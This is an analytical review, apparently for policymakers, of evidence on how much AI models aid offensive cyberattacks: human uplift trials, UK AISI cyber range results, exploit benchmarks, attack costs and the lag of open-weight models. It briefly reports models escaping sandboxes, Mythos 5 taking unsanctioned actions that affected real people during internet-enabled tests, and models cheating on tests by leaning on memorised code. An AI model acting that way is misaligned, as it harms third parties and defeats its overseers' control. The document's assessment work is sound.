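A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A real effect can easily fail this test in a small trial. With 157 people, each half has about 78, and dividing the halves by skill makes the groups even smaller.

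Suppose, for illustration, that novices made up half of each group, or 39 people per group, and that roughly half of them finished the easiest chain. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points, so an estimate of 18 points would be consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to a 40-point gain. A trial of that size would fail to detect a true 18-point effect nearly two times out of three. RAND's result on the easiest chain therefore doesn't rule out a benefit to novices large enough to worry a defender.

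The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. The two estimates differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points under the same assumptions. RAND describes this as limited evidence.

The harder chains are more informative because when nearly everybody in both groups fails, there is little random variation and the margin of error is much smaller. If two or three people in each group of 78 had finished, the margin would be about 5 points. The results are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make those chains feasible for people like these in the time they had.

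### The same challenges with newer agents

That finding was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisited the same challenges using AI available in April 2026. It used Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer itself, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Participants in the original trial had used models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. They had eight hours for the harder challenges.

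Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and model charges for all of them totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person supervised lightly, mainly to get past hung processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that both novices and fairly technical users could not solve the year before.

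This is an inference, because RAND did not recruit new novices or run a control group. The people who ran the agent worked for the institute that had run the trial, so they probably knew that the challenges were solvable and could recognise when the software was stuck. The models were also newer, an agent replaced the chatbots, and researchers replaced recruited participants, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. In one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so at least one run may have been easier than a fresh start. None of the targets had defenders who could notice an attack and respond, a limit that Sperisen and colleagues stress.

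Still, the change from nearly universal failure to success on every challenge is too large to attribute to who typed the prompts, particularly when the prompts were so simple. The later result is much better evidence of what a novice could do in spring 2026 than the original trial, even though the original was better designed.

Completion rates are also a flawed measure of uplift once an agent can finish a chain almost by itself. The measured uplift for any group is then roughly the share of its members who would have failed without the agent. This is close to 100 percentage points for novices on the harder chains and zero for experts who would all have succeeded anyway. The experts may still save most of a day's work.

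### Penetration testers with an AI agent

A newer trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did give some participants an agent. It matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network, whose internal parts they could reach only through an outer zone facing the internet.

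All 40 participants got a foothold in the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI then found a security flaw on an internal machine, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 26 points. People with AI also made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

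The same agent working alone made 22 valid findings but never got into the internal network. It kept exploring one application in the outer zone, while several of the human participants told their agents to drop unpromising targets and try others. Human direction helped a lot, at least for this model. An experienced intruder would probably give better direction than a beginner, though the trial did not test that separately.

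Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refused requests on safety grounds, so their study comes closer than RAND's to the situation of an attacker who can avoid safeguards. But they tested only one model on one network, with no active defenders. The highest individual score went to someone working without AI. Two people without AI got in through the network's gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do, and 12 of the 13 AI users who got inside went through the same application. Fixing that application might have stopped most of them, at least for a while.

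### Do experts gain more than beginners?

The most widely reported data on how much AI models help human attackers comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the AI-assisted and human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the 120 AI-assisted teams, 87 solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams.

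AI-assisted teams had a smaller advantage in solve rate among the top teams, but a larger one in speed. Across all teams, the AI-assisted ones had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as the human-only ones, but the ratio fell to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster overall and about 4.1 times as fast in the top twentieth. News reports often said that experienced teams gained more from AI, but this is true only of speed.

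The figures for ordinary teams are uncertain. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average, which conflicts with the 43%. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. In all the accounts, the top teams were much faster with AI. However, if Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI-assisted teams would be only six teams.

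The 3.2 figure also depends on how it was calculated. Hack The Box averaged the ratios of solve rates for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, while on another the rates are 5% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the average is 6, but the AI-assisted teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.2 times as high.

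The larger problem is self-selection. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and the ones that did may have been more skilled, better prepared or more serious about the contest. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so many of them may have been casual entrants. A later competition suggests how strong this effect could be. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observed that the teams using AI were those that needed it least. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance". The same caution applies to NeuroGrid, although Hack The Box calls it a controlled comparison.

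Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the finding, because employers have a reason to buy training if AI mostly speeds up people who are already skilled. Both reports recommend developing staff, and IT Brief New Zealand quoted the company's president as saying that the competitive advantage "will not come from AI adoption alone" but from training professionals to direct it. The data may still be accurate, but the finding would be more convincing if an independent source replicated it.

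Evidence from universities is mixed. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a finished program does without its source code. Each of the 24 novices and 24 experts worked on two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random. Novices' comprehension rose by about 98%, roughly to the experts' level. The experts barely improved, and false suggestions sometimes harmed their search for vulnerabilities. Basque and colleagues recruited the participants in 2024 and 2025, so the results are for much older models than those of late 2026.

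*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest. Experts wrote better prompts, with more technical detail, while many beginners repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. Some people who knew little about security but a lot about using AI still achieved competitive scores. The study had no randomised control group, so it can't show how much anyone gained, but poor prompting often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. An agent that directs its own work removes much of that obstacle, which would help beginners most.

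These studies conflict less than they seem to. An expert who can already solve most of a set of challenges has little room to solve more, so the benefit is mainly time saved. A beginner can both solve more challenges and solve them faster, provided the tool doesn't need much direction. As agents have come to need less direction, the gap between what beginners and experts can complete has probably narrowed.

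### Attackers who are already expert

No published trial appears to have tested operators from foreign intelligence services or military hacking units, the attackers who matter most to national security systems. RAND chose to study lower-skilled attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that researchers should state in advance which attacker a test represents, and proposes six attributes for doing so: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. An intelligence service differs from RAND's novices on all six. It can spend months on one target, build its own tools, and study a copy of the equipment it plans to attack.

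The models have also changed since most of these trials. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the two models that beat UK AISI's hardest test as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. No published trial has given experts models as strong as these. Anthropic's misuse study found that older ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers no longer work as well.

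For national security systems, the speed gain among skilled teams therefore deserves the most attention, even though the evidence for it is among the weakest. If the true gain is even half of Hack The Box's figure, a state team could do its technical work about twice as fast.

The effect on a whole operation would be smaller, because a model speeds up only part of the work. If technical work takes half the time and a model makes it four times as fast, the whole operation becomes 1.6 times as fast. Against an isolated network, where recruiting an insider or tampering with a supplier's product may take most of the time, technical work might take only a fifth. The same model would then make the operation less than 1.2 times as fast. But a service that is short of skilled hackers rather than time could use the hours it saves to prepare attacks on several more targets at once.

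These estimates leave out the kind of uplift that would be most dangerous, where a model lets an expert team break into a system it could not have broken into without it. The existing trials can't detect this well, because good human hackers can solve most of the challenges unaided. A better test would give experienced teams several weeks to attack a defended network with custom software, randomly assign half of them a current model, and count how many in each group got in.

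## What can the models do alone, and at what cost?

The danger from autonomous attacks depends largely on how often an unaided model succeeds and how much each attempt costs. The best public evidence on both comes from UK AISI, which lets models attack simulated networks and records how far they get.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Testers call this kind of simulated network a cyber range. UK AISI builds its ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged so that each step of the attack leads to the next. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help towards a goal, such as reaching a protected piece of data.

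The Last Ones is a cyber range that represents a small company's network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the range as having about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate segments of the network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The report estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, while AISI's earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put it at 14.

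Cooling Tower is a cyber range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery such as pumps and valves. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to finish it. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed the range in April 2026, it got stuck in the part of the attack that runs through ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

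### Results up to mid-2026

The table shows average progress on The Last Ones. AISI stops each attempt at a fixed number of tokens, which are chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes. Developers charge by the token.

| Model | Date | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
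| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models | July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The first complete attack came in April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later gave the figure as 3. By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the range.

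Average step counts make the earlier models look better than they were, because the later steps take longer. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for all 32. If three of the ten attempts in April reached step 32 and all ten averaged 22, the seven failures averaged about 18, well short of the end.

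Ten attempts is also a small sample, so the difference between 3 and 6 completions for the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. Cooling Tower gives better evidence that the later version had improved. Models from early 2026 completed fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that reassesses the threat only when a company launches a new model would have missed this improvement.

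Another model soon matched Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. This is a good objection to the idea that Anthropic had a special model, but it is not reassuring about the threat, because it means two companies had reached this level by the spring.

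### Zero Energy and the newest models

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

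The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, with automated protection on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models had a network connection but no login details. They had to obtain the credentials of the research domain's main administrator account, and AISI gave them no other guidance. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

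GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used the five-hour figure, although it was the best of 12 runs.

Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Like The Last Ones, the test therefore mostly measured how well a model gets from a foothold to full control. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards,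 so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

Still, this was a large advance since April. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, or can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided. AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6.2 Astra at this level.

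There is less evidence about other companies' newest models. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities and less prone to escape from test environments (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). AISI appears to have published no range results for Mythos 5.2 or for Google's Gemini 4 models. It plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, but no like-for-like comparison exists yet, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The closest is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in which neither June's Claude Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the institute's hardest range.

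AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test. In 9 of 43 earlier runs with internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Buying more progress with computing

The same model gets further if it can use more tokens, because it can explore more of the network and try again after reaching a dead end. AISI's paper on the two ranges found that each tenfold increase in the token budget let models complete about the same number of additional steps, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

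Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps, it would have needed close to a billion tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. For an attacker, using the better model was therefore worth about as much as having ten times as many tokens.

Spending more requires no technical skill, so a well-funded but inexperienced attacker can do it as easily as an expert. The option to spend more also makes a failed test hard to interpret. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. For the same reason, the institute describes its successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

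XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found Mythos Preview extremely precise for each token it used, but the model was expensive. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time.

### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

In a cyber range, a model may get a long way with stolen passwords and badly configured machines. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests only the more specialised skill of turning a software flaw into a working exploit. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Chrome's developers have already fixed all of them, and the model gets the patch to study.

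The benchmark gives partial credit for 16 markers of progress, grouped into five tiers (*Stopping Is Not the Limit*, 2026). The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code, and the second is making the program misbehave or crash. The third is reading or changing memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such faults, and the fourth is doing so outside the sandbox. The highest tier includes arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program they choose.

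In May, Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) reported that all nine models tested could reach the faulty code for nearly every vulnerability. The eight publicly available models often caused crashes but could not reliably get past the sandbox, while the ninth, Mythos Preview, could. Two months later, UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

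That result is also out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, according to Goryachev (2026). These scores are not directly comparable with 20 out of 41, because a model can earn partial credit without running its own code. But a perfect score should mean that GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the ladder on every task.

OpenAI also tried the model on a version of the test rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and it scored only 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen published discussions of the older ones during training. Which score matters more depends on how quickly the target installs patches. An attacker needs recent flaws to get into an up-to-date machine, but the perfect score on older flaws is more worrying for a classified system that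 is a year behind on updates.

ExploitBench also doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested this on current commercial software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database system and a common browser, although the browser's protective sandbox was turned off for the test. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and 30% of the "Medium" ones.

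XBOW's tests suggest one reason isolated systems may be harder targets. Mythos Preview did worse without access to a running copy of the software than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. An outsider attacking custom software on an isolated network may have neither a running copy nor the source code.

### The cyber time horizon

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a human expert would need. To estimate it, researchers run the model on many tasks, each with an assigned expert time, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

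A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task of length t is h / (h + t), where h is its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours would then have an 80% horizon of only 45 minutes, though real curves may be steeper or shallower. AISI usually reports the 80% horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above both trend lines, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

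Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts to estimate how quickly AI offensive cyber capabilities double. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Capabilities multiply by about 2.8 a year if they double every eight months, by 4.3 at Lyptus's 5.7 months, and by 5.9 at AISI's 4.7 months.

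The two more recent estimates are fairly close, given how different their methods were. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and a limit of two million tokens, while AISI used 80% and 2.5 million. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check doesn't cover errors in how long the tasks take people. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

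The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizon itself. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Peters (2025), which used different benchmarks and gave each model a single try, estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. If that estimate were comparable with Lyptus's three hours for February 2026, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from how the researchers ran the tests.

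AISI's tasks are also now too short to measure the most capable models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The published doubling times therefore describe progress only up to about spring 2026, and measuring the horizon of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would require much longer tasks.

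### What one successful attack costs

The average cost of a success is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 1.7 attempts on average, so the attacker pays for about 1.7 attempts per success. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, and a failure costs the attacker nothing else.
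- The attacker already has access to the network, and the model has no safeguards to get around.
- A human expert charges $100 an hour, takes 20 hours and always succeeds, for a total of $2,000.
- One pound is worth $1.30.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of one full attempt to attack a simulated company network at about £65 ($85). No public model could finish the attack then, so that price covered only a partial intrusion. The first two rows below combine the March price with success rates from mid-2026. The third row multiplies the price by five because Mythos-class models cost more, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview might cost five times as much as an Opus model. The last two rows use the actual median costs from Zero Energy.

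| Case | Price per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Expert's cost compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March price, The Last Ones | $85 | 60% | $140 | 14 times as high |
| March price, The Last Ones | $85 | 70% | $120 | 17 times as high |
| Five times the March price, The Last Ones | $420 | 60% | $700 | 3 times as high |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 100% | $168 | 12 times as high |
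| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 100% | $429 | 5 times as high |

The model is cheaper in every row, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 20 hours of expert time is an estimate for The Last Ones, and AISI has given no expert time for Zero Energy, which is significantly harder. An expert would probably need longer for Zero Energy, which would increase the model's advantage. But the average cost of a run is probably somewhat higher than the median, because a few slow runs can be very expensive. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, its cost per success would rise to about $215.

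For a criminal group, a saving of this size could make many more targets worth attacking. A foreign intelligence service would care much more about the staff time than about $2,000. Attacking 1,000 networks like The Last Ones would take 20,000 expert hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person. Model runs against them would cost $168,000, at $168 each. Each run wouldn't be much quicker than a person, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, but the service could do many runs at once.

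### Missing defenders, alarms and dead ends

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defensive software and no one watching the network, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team to investigate and respond. The cost calculation depends heavily on these gaps in defense, because they let the attacker fail and try again.

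Suppose instead that the defenders notice half of all failed attempts and permanently lock the attacker out when they do. With a 60% success rate per attempt, the attacker's chance of eventually getting in falls from near certainty to 75%. With a 30% success rate, it falls to 46%. If the defenders notice every failure, the attacker gets only one try, so the low cost of repeating attempts doesn't help.

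It is unclear how often defenders would notice these attacks. The NCSC found in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Later models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks rose from 51% to 52%, while the average on multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%.

In both of the original ranges, the designers also made sure that a route existed, so it always makes sense for a model to keep trying. A real attacker can't tell whether a network is impossible to break into or just needs more attempts, and has to decide when to give up. Suppose only a quarter of networks have a route that the model could find, and the attacker makes up to three attempts on each network at the March price, with a 60% chance of success per attempt where a route exists. The cost per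 success rises from $140 to about $950, because most of the money is spent on networks that the model could never have broken into.

Zero Energy is a better test of this because it removed the planted route, though the router mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. That should give the first separate figure for how often a model can get in, which is the harder part of attacking an isolated network.

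## How soon will adversaries have the same ability?

The best results on UK AISI's ranges came from closed models, which developers can monitor and restrict. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for the tests. An adversary who wants the same ability must get around a developer's controls or obtain a comparable model that has none. Open-weight models are the easiest to track because researchers can download them and run the same tests.

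### The repair window

If an agency uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a command system today, an adversary with weaker models may miss it. But within months somebody will probably publish an open-weight model that can find the flaw, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The agency's window for repairs is the time before that release, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls a "preparation time" for defenders.

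Anthropic used the same reasoning when it limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April. The company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure does not show how many they have since repaired.

Defenders have less than the full lag to install a fix, because someone must first find the flaw and write the fix. If the lag is five months, an agency that searches for one month and waits two more for the supplier's patch has two months left to test the patch, carry it across the air gap and get it approved. If those steps take six months, the system stays exposed for four months.

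A published fix can also end the window early. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, GLM-5.3's lag behind the best closed models hardly matters.

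### How far behind the open-weight models are

To measure the lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find a closed model with a similar score, and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026 AISI did this with 70 single-skill tasks, and separately with its ranges. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, used several hacking benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimates the lag from Epoch's own cyber index. The last row below comes from AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

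| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, single skills | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, full ranges | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, benchmarks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry, cyber index | Closed frontier in general | 6 to 7 months |
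| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI, new ranges | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its single-skill results, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

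The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one full run of a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones.

All these estimates describe past gaps. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind February's models but far behind April's. In CAISI's testing on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark, it earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

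Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, was about five months behind the leading American models on The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The five-month estimate is based on Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in February.

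Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. It never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models managed it in 20 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. Bad luck can't explain a gap this large, since a model that succeeded even 7% of the time would fail all 41 tasks only about one time in twenty.

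Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. Fasano and colleagues found that it was good at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may gain if customers or regulators distrust Chinese models, but Irregular also got strong results. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

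In a separate test on open-source software, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Closed models also use memorised code, so this may not change the lag much. But neither kind of model can have memorised custom government code that was never public, so both may do worse on it than their bug-finding scores suggest.

By December the open-weight developers had clearly reproduced the spring jump. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the first of AISI's new ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 completed it in 2 of 10. Each success with Kimi cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, but they show that Kimi can carry out this kind of attack. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while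 the ability of openly available models had risen.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models at some point in 2027. Himes's six-month deadline is consistent with both estimates.

### How adversaries could catch up faster

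A company can copy some of a stronger model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

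The agencies believed that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic had already said in February that it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security.

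Distillation can only pass on what the stronger model will answer. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this may be why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. Epoch AI's estimates fit that explanation, since the four-month lag it reported for general ability in May was shorter than its later estimate for cyber. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and about four in cyber.

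According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added its own training data and practice environments to make GLM-5.3 a better coding agent, and the model also became very good at discovering exploits. Filters on American models probably slow the copying of attack skills, but a developer can also train a model in those skills without copying them.

Stealing a model's weights would immediately remove an adversary's lag. It might even put the adversary ahead of most defenders if the developer had not yet released the model. The adversary would also escape the developer's monitoring and filters. Running the model would still take a large data centre, which a major state can supply. There appears to be no public evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The closest case in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) is the 2024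 indictment of a former Google engineer, whom prosecutors accused of sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies.

An adversary can also improve the software around a model it already has. The consulting firm Booz Allen set nine American and nine Chinese models to break into a corporate network without any supporting tools. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos after Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, a kind of scaffolding.

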